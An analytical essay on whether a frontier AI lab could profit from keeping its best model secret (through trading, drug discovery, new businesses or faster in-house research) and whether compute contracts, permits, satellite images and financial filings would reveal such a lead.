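Anthropic appears to value its own use of Claude very highly. Situational Awareness estimated that the company accounts for about a third of all Claude use. If so, and if customers paid $17.0 billion for the rest in the third quarter of 2026, the in-house share would have been worth about $8.5 billion at the same average price. Anthropic was short of computing power at the time. According to Rijo, the company's amended filing mainly attributes its $567 million operating loss for the quarter to two items, including $5.0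 billion for computing power rented at short notice, at significantly higher prices than under long contracts. A company that pays extra for computing power and still keeps that much of its own product must expect a large return, unless most of its in-house use runs when customers don't need the chips.

### Trading on a better model

Trading looks like the quickest way to make money from a secret model. It needs no customers, and Renaissance Technologies has protected its trading methods for decades. Forecasting prices from public information also raises no insider-trading problem, however accurate the forecasts are.

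A lab would struggle to pay for its computing power by trading. Jane Street and Citadel Securities, two of the largest trading firms, had net trading revenue of about $20.5 billion and $9.7 billion in 2024. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its existing contracts, mostly for computing power, in the year from October 2026. Even if a lab took all of both firms' revenue, it could pay that bill for only about five months, before paying any traders. Jane Street has grown since 2024 and made $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2025, but four quarters like that would cover only about seven months.

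Trading also becomes less profitable per dollar as more money follows the same strategy. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a share will rise by 0.5%, and that buying $100 million of it raises the average price the lab pays by 0.1%. This increase tends to grow with the square root of the order's size, so it would be 0.2% on $400 million and 0.5% on $2.5 billion, cancelling the gain. The most profitable order is about $1.1 billion, which earns $1.9 million. An order twice that size earns only about $0.6 million.

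A better model would find more opportunities, but this limit would still apply to each one. Other traders would also trade less, or more cautiously, if they kept losing. Trading could support a small lab, as High-Flyer's money did for DeepSeek, but it is unlikely to support one that spends as much as Anthropic.

### Betting on other companies' shares

A lab could also trade on the knowledge that its model exists. On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Someone who had bet $1 billion against Nvidia the previous Friday would have made about $170 million. High-Flyer knew about R1 before the market did, though there is no public evidence that it made such a bet.

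US law would probably allow a lab to trade in other companies' shares while keeping its lead secret. Insider trading is a kind of fraud, so it requires deceiving someone to whom the trader owes a duty. A lab owes that duty to its own shareholders, so it can't buy back its shares while hiding a lead, but it normally owes nothing to the shareholders of a chipmaker or a software company.

The main case on trading in another company's shares is *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner at a law firm advising Grand Metropolitan on a planned bid for Pillsbury. He made more than $4.3 million by buying Pillsbury shares and options before the bid became public. The Supreme Court held that someone who secretly trades on information entrusted to them defrauds its owner. Grand Metropolitan owned the information, so it could have bought some Pillsbury shares itself before announcing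 the bid.

Suppose Northgate, the invented lab from earlier, has a model that can do most of what a listed accounting-software company sells. If Northgate bets against that company's shares, it uses its own information and deceives nobody who entrusted it with a secret. The bet resembles Texas Gulf Sulphur buying land from owners who didn't know what was under it. No court seems to have ruled on a lab doing this, but existing US cases favor Northgate.

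But the trade would probably be illegal if Northgate had learned of the software company's falling sales from confidential files the company uploaded to Northgate's model, because that information belongs to the company. Northgate also couldn't legally spread false rumors about the company to help its bet.

Northgate's staff would have much less freedom to trade. In 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes he bought options on Incyte, a similar company whose shares were likely to rise on the news. The SEC sued him over this practice, known as shadow trading, and a jury found him liable in 2024. A Northgate engineer who bet against the accounting-software company without permission would run the same legal risk, because the information belongs to Northgate.

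European law is less favorable to the lab. The Market Abuse Regulation bars trading on inside information even if the trader breaches no duty, and information can qualify even if it relates to the listed company only indirectly. Northgate's knowledge of its own model could qualify if the software company were listed in Frankfurt.

Even where it is legal, this kind of trading works badly with secrecy. The bet pays off only when the rest of the market learns what the lab knows, or when the lab's products start taking the other company's customers. Until then, the lab's money is tied up in a position that could lose value for unrelated reasons. A lab that expected to keep its lead secret for only a few months could wait, but if it planned to do so for longer, the bet would mostly give it a growing incentive to end the secrecy.

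### Drugs and materials

A model that could design valuable drugs might eventually earn more than any trading firm. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet spun out of DeepMind in 2021, is the best test of this so far. It builds on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and has the support of one of the world's richest companies.

Isomorphic still chose to work with partners. In January 2024 it announced agreements with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth nearly $3 billion. Only $82.5 million was due up front, and the rest depended on the drugs reaching agreed milestones or succeeding. The upfront money would cover about ten hours of Anthropic's contracted bills. Isomorphic raised $600 million in March 2025, its first outside funding.

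Isomorphic also fell behind its own schedule. Demis Hassabis, who runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind, had expected an AI-designed drug to enter human trials by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the target to the end of 2026. A better model can shorten the search for a promising molecule, but making the molecule and testing it in animals and people still takes time.

The wait for a payoff matters more than its size. Suppose a new drug has a 10% chance of being approved ten years from now and would be worth $20 billion on approval. At a discount rate of 10% a year, it is worth about $770 million today. If a secret model doubled the chance of approval, the drug would be worth about $1.5 billion today, but the lab would still have to fund ten years of work first. The lab could sell the rights earlier, but it would have to show the buyer its evidence.

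New materials don't need clinical trials, but predicting them is only the first step toward a product. In 2023 DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them likely to be stable. Two materials scientists who examined the predictions found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. A lab would still have to find out which materials are cheap to manufacture, and then build a factory or find a company that has one.

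A company that used its model to discover drugs could keep a new molecule secret in its own laboratory, but patent applications normally become public after 18 months, and clinical trials involve doctors, patients and regulators. Outsiders would notice an unusually good drug program before they learned of the model behind it. Ten successes in unrelated diseases would look suspicious because, unlike a single success, they would be hard to attribute to luck.

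### Cheaper operations and new businesses

AlphaEvolve gives an idea of how much a lab can save by using an AI system in-house. Google DeepMind reported that a program AlphaEvolve wrote recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%.

Google hasn't put a dollar value on these savings. Alphabet spent about $91 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly servers and data centers. If AlphaEvolve let it avoid 0.7% of that spending, it would save about $640 million a year. That is an excellent return on a research project, but less than four days of sales at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

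A lab also can't save more than it spends. If a lab had 4,000 employees who each cost $1 million a year, replacing all of them would save $4 billion a year, less than Anthropic paid for short-term computing power in one quarter. The lab could save more on computing, but if it found a way to train models for half the cost, it would probably train bigger models instead of keeping the savings.

Measures of staff use are so far a poor guide to savings. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's tool for delegating work to AI agents. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the median amount of text staff generated with AI rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026. But a lawyer who generates 13 times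 as much text has not done 13 times as much legal work, and staff may have to spend time reading the extra text.

More boldly, the lab could compete with its customers. It could start its own insurer, software company or law firm and keep all the profit, instead of selling a model to existing firms for a fraction of what it saves them. The market would be far larger than the lab's own costs.

The lab would soon run into things that AI can't speed up much. An insurer needs licenses, capital and customers who trust it to pay their claims. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and the project, which became Waymo, didn't open a fully driverless taxi service to the public until October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. Cars are an extreme case because mistakes can kill people. Software would be much faster, and a lab could probably launch dozens of products in a year. But business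 customers take time to switch, and if the lab competed with the companies that buy its models, they would have a reason to buy from someone else.

New businesses are also more visible than trading. If a company with 50 employees began selling accounting software, tax advice and video games that were all better than the market leaders', people would ask how. The lab could hide behind subsidiaries with different names for a while, or launch only a few ordinary-looking products, but each precaution would reduce its earnings.

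### Faster AI research

People who think a lab would keep its best model in-house mostly expect the lab to use it for AI research. This use has no obvious limit, because each improved model can help build a better one. Outsiders would also have nothing to test.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. It was published on November 18 and has the same main title as the September report. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes the figures. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

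The agents are much better at some jobs than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

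In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. The median had been a little over $600 in mid-August, and Emberson finds the same pace of growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. That pace can't last long. If 1,000 researchers each used $2,400 a day for 250 working days, the total would be $600 million a year, but six more monthly doublings would raise it to about $38 billion. OpenAI would then have to take a great deal of capacity away from customers or buy much more.

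OpenAI's report also allows a rough test of the inequality. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically trade 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. Suppose a team of ten gives up four people for those three months, and each person costs $1 million a year. The agents are then worth $1 million to the remaining six, which is what the other four would have cost over that time. At $2,400 each per day, the six would use about $900,000 of AI over 63 working days. If OpenAI's gross margin is like Anthropic's, supplying that AI would cost it about $230,000.

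On these figures, in-house research is worth more than four times what it costs, but only slightly more than customers would pay for the same computing power. The two uses are much closer in value than the growth in usage suggests. A good researcher may be worth several times their pay to a lab, and the calculation leaves out whatever a sale would give rivals. Both factors would favor keeping the computing power in-house.

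Anthropic reports a similar shift. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Code volume is a poor measure of progress, and a better one is the share of AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, though the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

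The best evidence that all this activity produces better models is METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. But the estimated speedup falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other labs' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

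The speed-up was also harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend. In-house research can therefore create a larger lead than is visible from a lab's public models, even if the lab lets evaluators in.

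In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report contrary evidence from a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. Agents may speed up other parts of research long before they can come up with new ideas.

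Google DeepMind has made mixed public statements about whether AI is speeding up its own progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's top executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

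The October statement deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while an executive promoting a new model has a reason to make the company sound ahead. But both statements could be true. AI might be contributing a lot to each new model while other work gets harder, so the overall pace stays the same. Or the benefits might have arrived too recently to show up in October's index.

Waiting for experiments can also limit the speed-up. Suppose people's work takes up 60% of the time in a research project and waiting for experiments takes up the other 40%. If AI makes the people's work five times faster, the project finishes about 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI does that work instantly, the project finishes only 2.5 times as fast. To go much faster, the lab needs either more computing power or experiments that use less of it.

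Using a lead only in-house takes money, which research doesn't bring in. A lab that doubles its research pace has a more valuable model at the end of the year, but it still needs cash to pay its cloud provider. Anthropic's cash would last a couple of years without any sales. A lab with less saved would have to sell products or shares much sooner.

Giving up sales can also slow later research. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 up to the time of writing. Companies spend much of that revenue on more computing power. If a lab sells $1 worth of computing for $4, it can replace what it used and buy three times as much again, before other costs. To be the better choice, in-house research must also be worth more than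 the extra computing those sales would fund.

### Selling old models and keeping the best

A lab can escape part of the trade-off by keeping its best model in-house and selling an older one. The older model sells for less, but rivals learn little from it because it is already on the market.

Suppose a lab pays $20 billion a year for 20 units of computing power. Customers would pay $4 billion for the work its best model can do with one unit, or $3 billion for the work of an older model. Selling even a little access to the best model would cost the lab $30 billion in future profit, because rivals could distill it. In-house research returns $9 billion a unit on the first five units, $5 billion a unit on the next five, $2 billion a unit on the five after that, and $1 billion a unit on the last five. These returns all arrive after the year ends.

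| Plan | Total gain, after paying for computing | Cash left at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the best model, no in-house use | $30 billion | $60 billion |
| Sell an older model, no in-house use | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Use everything in-house | $65 billion | −$20 billion |
| Half in-house, half selling the best model | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| Half in-house, half selling an older model | $80 billion | $10 billion |

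The last plan brings the largest total gain and still covers its own costs. Using everything in-house brings the second-largest gain, but the lab would need to find $20 billion. Selling the best model brings in the most cash, so a lab that was nearly broke might choose it anyway.

The ranking of these options depends on the invented numbers. If releasing the best model would cost less than $10 billion in future profit, the lab would profit most by selling it while keeping half its computing power for research. If research returned only half as much, the lab would profit most by selling the older model and keeping just five units of computing power for itself. Selling the older model also works only if customers will still pay for it, so the plan suits a lab that is already ahead. A lab whose second-best model trailed its rivals' products would have to release its best one or cover its costs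 from savings.

Trading or cost savings could add a few billion dollars a year without changing the basic plan. A lab might use its best model to run its data centers and perhaps manage some of its cash, while revenue from older models covered most of its costs. Drug discovery would make more sense for a lab that expected to keep its lead for many years.

This strategy would be hard to spot because ordinary labs already do a mild version of it. Anthropic sold other models for months while its staff used Mythos Preview, and every lab uses some of its computing power for research. Stronger evidence would be a lab that turned away customers, or raised prices to reduce demand, while giving its own researchers more computing power. A chip shortage could explain the higher prices, but not why the share of computing power used in-house kept rising if sales to customers were more profitable.

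Company accounts could help reveal a hidden lead if they separated the cost of serving customers from the cost of research and staff use. A rising share of spending on research would be weak evidence by itself, since a lab that was falling behind might also spend heavily to catch up. It would be stronger evidence if the lab's released models improved at the same modest pace as its rivals' while its research spending grew much faster. Large trading gains, or a sudden fall in operating costs that managers couldn't explain, would also be worth investigating.

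Published figures on staff use can unintentionally reveal that a lab has a new model. OpenAI's September report included a chart showing that its researchers' daily use jumped in late July. Willison guessed that this was when staff got access to Astra, which wasn't yet on sale. OpenAI had already announced Astra when it published the chart, so the chart revealed nothing important. A lab with a model it had never mentioned would have a good reason to stop publishing such charts.

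## Would compute, energy and hiring records give a lead away?

Compute, energy and hiring records would show how large a lab is, and often how large it plans to become, but probably not how good its models are. Building AI leaves traces in contracts, permits, accounts, power use and hiring. A lab's executives can decline to discuss an unreleased model, but the data center it runs on still needs a substation, backup generators and a permit for their exhaust.

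### Who records what

| Trace | Who holds the record | What it shows | When outsiders can see it | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chip contracts | Listed suppliers, in reports to investors | What a lab spends | Typically one to four months after signing | Prices vary, and many customers go unnamed |
| Building and air permits | Local and state governments | Number of buildings, backup power | Often before construction ends | Plans change, and some permits are not online |
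| Grid connection requests | Utilities and grid operators | How much power a developer wants | Often years before the power flows | Developers ask in several places and drop some requests |
| Satellite images | Imaging companies | Stage of construction, cooling equipment | Days or weeks after a change | Power estimates often off by up to 1.4 times, sometimes more |
| Power agreements | Generating companies and regulators | Amount of power and start date | Often years ahead | The power may run ordinary computing |
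| Job advertisements | The lab's own website | Skills and locations the lab wants | The same day | An advertisement isn't a hire |

Many of these records appear before the computing capacity does. Large AI data centers take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Power agreements can come even earlier. In September 2024 Constellation announced that Microsoft would buy 20 years of power from its closed reactor at Three Mile Island, which it did not expect to restart until 2028. Rivals therefore often have a year or more to notice that a lab is about to add capacity, but they get no such warning if the lab makes its gain on machines it already has.

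Checking one record against another helps. In Memphis, xAI applied for permits for 15 gas turbines, but in the spring of 2025 an environmental group published aerial photographs that showed 35.

Job advertisements appear quickly but are hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings. If AI took over a lab's research, the lab might stop advertising for junior engineers. But it might also stop because it was short of money, and a lab hiding a lead could leave its old advertisements up.

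### From a photograph to a count of chips

Epoch AI has published the most detailed public work on data centers. Its *Methodology* explains that researchers find sites through news, company announcements and satellite images, then look for the large cooling units, rows of backup generators and substation that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Permits often give the capacity of the generators, which companies usually match to the site's peak demand, though less reliably at the largest sites.

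Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI's researchers count and measure the fans, then compare them with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google site in Omaha, they estimated about 210 megawatts of cooling from seven towers with two fans each, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

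The method can also produce large errors. The researchers initially mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts of power, far too much for a building of that size. They now expect 80% of their power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The model doesn't cover some of Amazon's data centers because they have no visible fans.

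Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 96 sites, whose computers can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%. The best public database may therefore omit more than half of the world's capacity.

Other trackers don't always agree with Epoch AI. *Data Centers 2026*, from Data Center Richness, notes that Epoch AI found Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, was the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its model to private clients, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so a lab watching its rivals could buy a second estimate.

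OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, shows how to get from power to training capacity. Epoch AI puts the power available to its computers at 824 megawatts. Suppose all the chips are Nvidia GB200s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that each needs about 2,090 watts, including its share of the other equipment, and does the work of 2.53 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. The calculation is then

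824,000,000 / 2,090 ≈ 394,000 chips, and 394,000 × 2.53 ≈ 997,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's own figure is 1,019,000, but it rests on similar assumptions, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic more than the answer.

An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision labs commonly use for training. If training runs achieve 40% of that, which is a guess, Abilene could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so in that time Abilene could train about 300 models of that size, or one model using about 300 times as much compute. If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the number of models could be anywhere from about 220 to 430.

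### What suppliers reveal about their customers

A lab that publishes nothing still appears in other companies' financial disclosures. SpaceX's prospectus, filed on May 20, 2026, disclosed Anthropic's monthly payments of $1.25 billion for computing power. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* adds that Anthropic would get full use of the Colossus 1 data center and pay less in May and June while capacity ramped up. Rivals learned all this five months before Anthropic published its own prospectus.

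The price is harder to convert into a number of chips. At $1.40 an hour for each H100-equivalent, close to what Epoch AI assumes for large contracts in 2025, $15 billion a year would rent about 1.2 million of them, twice as many as xAI was using in total at the end of 2025. Anthropic must be paying far more than 2025 prices or renting more than Colossus 1, and a rival that knew only the dollar figure could easily have overestimated Anthropic's new capacity by a factor of two.

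The contract's length is also a poor guide to Anthropic's plans. The contract could be worth nearly $45 billion over its full term, but the 90-day exit clause means it may end early. PitchBook's *Anthropic The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

Some filings reveal a customer without naming it. In June 2025 Oracle disclosed a cloud contract that would bring in more than $30 billion a year starting in fiscal 2028, and within a month the press had identified the customer as OpenAI. That September, Oracle reported that its order book had grown from $138 billion to $455 billion in three months. Nvidia's annual report referred to "one AI research and deployment company", the description OpenAI uses for itself, that bought a meaningful amount of Nvidia computing capacity through cloud providers.

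Outsiders can limit their estimates of a company's compute spending even when it isn't among its supplier's largest customers. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, took in $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 45% and 20% of it, and no other customer provided more than 10%. From these shares, Epoch AI's researchers could work out that Meta, which had a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave, was spending at most $800 million a year under it, about a third of the rate it would eventually reach.

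Lenders and shareholders leave records too. Amazon's quarterly report describes a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power (Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). According to Smalera, bankers were arranging about $36 billion of debt in June 2026 to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, reportedly for data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Lenders of that much money want to know where the chips, which are their collateral, will be.

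Companies can still remove details before they publish. An early draft of SpaceX's prospectus put the cost of building its first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. The public version omitted the figure, and outsiders know about it only because PitchBook saw the draft, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

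### How much Anthropic's listing added

Anthropic's listing shows how much outsiders had missed. In early September 2026, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) put the commitments in the company's announcements at more than $180 billion. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gave a much higher total. A leaked draft of the prospectus pointed to as much as $750 billion, including up to $150 billion still under negotiation (Parekh). The amended filing on November 2 gave $895.4 billion.

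Someone relying on Anthropic's announcements would have known about roughly a fifth of that figure, and a reader of The Information about 58%. Part of the difference was new business rather than existing commitments that had been kept secret. The commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between two filings, according to Rijo.

The filing also lets rivals estimate how fast Anthropic plans to grow. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion over the following 12 months, according to EconoTimes, so its spending should rise by at least three-quarters. Rivals could use that figure in their own planning, but they would learn nothing from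 it about Anthropic's next model.

### Equal chips, unequal models

Computing power is a poor guide to which lab has the best model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the leading labs were using at the end of 2025:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
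| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute. Less than two months later, its staff were using Mythos Preview, which Amodei has said gave the company a lead of several months. OpenAI may have had an equally good model in-house, but nobody could have identified Anthropic as the likely leader from chip counts.

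Much of the gap between a lab's computing power and its ability comes from better methods. If two labs each have a million H100-equivalents and one finds a way to train the same model with a third of the computing power, that lab can do what would take its rival three million. Their data centers, contracts and electricity bills could still be identical. Training methods also differ in how much ability they add for the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* suggests that reasoning training, the technique behind o1, probably has higher marginal returns in current models.

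Finding a better method doesn't necessarily take a large site either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 improvements to pretraining used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates that developers could have found about half of them with no more than eight H100s. By Epoch AI's figures, eight H100s need about 12 kilowatts, roughly 1/70,000 of the power at Abilene. The most demanding improvements need a lot of hardware, and their requirements have been doubling every year, so finding better methods may come to require larger sites.

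A lab with a decisive lead would want more chips to exploit it, and a sudden rush to buy them might reveal the lead. But Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a secret gain led a lab to buy 50% more computing than it otherwise would have, outsiders would probably attribute the increase to strong demand. Outsiders can learn more about OpenAI's abilities from the loss figures it chose to publish in November than from any of its building permits.

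### Comparing computing power with customer use

One proposed test compares a lab's total computing power with the amount its customers use. If the lab had far more than it needed to serve them, it might be secretly running many AI systems to do research.

Every frontier lab would look suspicious on this test, because research already takes so much of its computing power. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and estimated that less than a third of it served customers. That leaves at least $5.9 billion for everything else. Anthropic disclosed this spending, but the accounts don't show how much of it paid for training, experiments or AI agents doing research.

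Outsiders cannot tell from aerial photographs whether a data center is doing research or serving customers. An AI agent rewriting a training program runs on the same chips as a chatbot answering a customer, and uses power in much the same way. Data centers typically average only 60% to 80% of their power capacity, so a lab could use idle chips for research without building anything. The extra power use would appear in electricity meter readings but not in photographs.

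If a lab doesn't publish its accounts, outsiders would have to estimate from its sales how much computing its customers use. Anthropic's figures show that such estimates can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* puts Anthropic's cost of computing for customers in 2025 at $2.7 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, or 60 cents per dollar. At that rate, the $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 would have required $9.8 billion of computing, more than Anthropic's entire computing bill. Computing for customers actually cost under $3 billion, or less than 19 cents per dollar. The two sets of accounts may define these costs differently, but outsiders using the 2025 ratio would have concluded that Anthropic had no computing power left for research.

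To do the comparison properly, they would need to know how much text customers generate, how much computing each model uses to do it, and how many chips sit idle. They would also need to decide whether to count the chips that cloud companies use to run the lab's models for their own customers, which could change the total by 10% to 25%. A lab could spoil the comparison by moving customers to a smaller model that needs half as many chips. The lab's sales would stay the same, but half the chips serving those customers would become available for other work.

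The amount of computing outsiders are looking for may also be small. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research took two-thirds of Anthropic's total computing, that was about 8% of the total. Epoch AI's estimate of that total ranges from 29% below its central figure to 44% above it, so AI-driven research could double without outsiders noticing.

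Labs could supply some of the missing numbers themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes that labs report how they allocate computing power and how much of their research AI performs, and says that outside evaluators will check Anthropic's figures. These reports would be much more useful than satellite images for spotting a lead. But a lab that wanted to hide its lead would not volunteer a report, and its silence would look less suspicious while most of its rivals weren't reporting either.

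### What an unknown company could hide

Compute, energy and hiring records are much better at ruling out a secret project by an unknown company. To match the computing power xAI had at the end of 2025, the smallest total among the five leading labs, such a company would need about 243,000 GB200 chips and 510 megawatts, based on the figures used for Abilene. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, this would cost about $19 billion. A single site of that size would be the fifth largest in the database. In the United States, its builders would have to deal with a local permit office, a utility, a chip supplier and probably several banks without anyone asking who the customer was.

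Renting would be less conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* finds that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which leaves plenty for others to rent. At $1.40 an hour, the company would pay about $7.5 billion a year. US accounting rules require suppliers to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of their revenue. The company's payments would have made up nearly all of CoreWeave's revenue at its early 2026 rate, but far less than 10% of Amazon's or Microsoft's. The company could also spread its work over many sites of less than 100 megawatts, which Epoch AI is more likely to miss, or build in a country that publishes few permits.

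An unknown competitor would still have to find the money. Safe Superintelligence has published almost nothing and has raised a reported $3 billion. If it spent all of that on renting compute, it could get about 245,000 H100-equivalents for one year, which is 40% of what xAI had. An unknown competitor on the scale of a frontier lab is therefore very unlikely, unless a government is paying. A small company with a much better method is harder to rule out, but it would need far more hardware to turn that method into a decisive lead.

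A known lab already has the chips, and everyone has a good explanation for them. Its cloud provider may know more than other outsiders, because it can measure how hard each group of chips is working. But the provider usually can't tell what the chips are working on, and it has promised to keep its customer's business confidential. Amazon, which provides cloud computing to Anthropic, also owns a stake in the company worth tens of billions of dollars.
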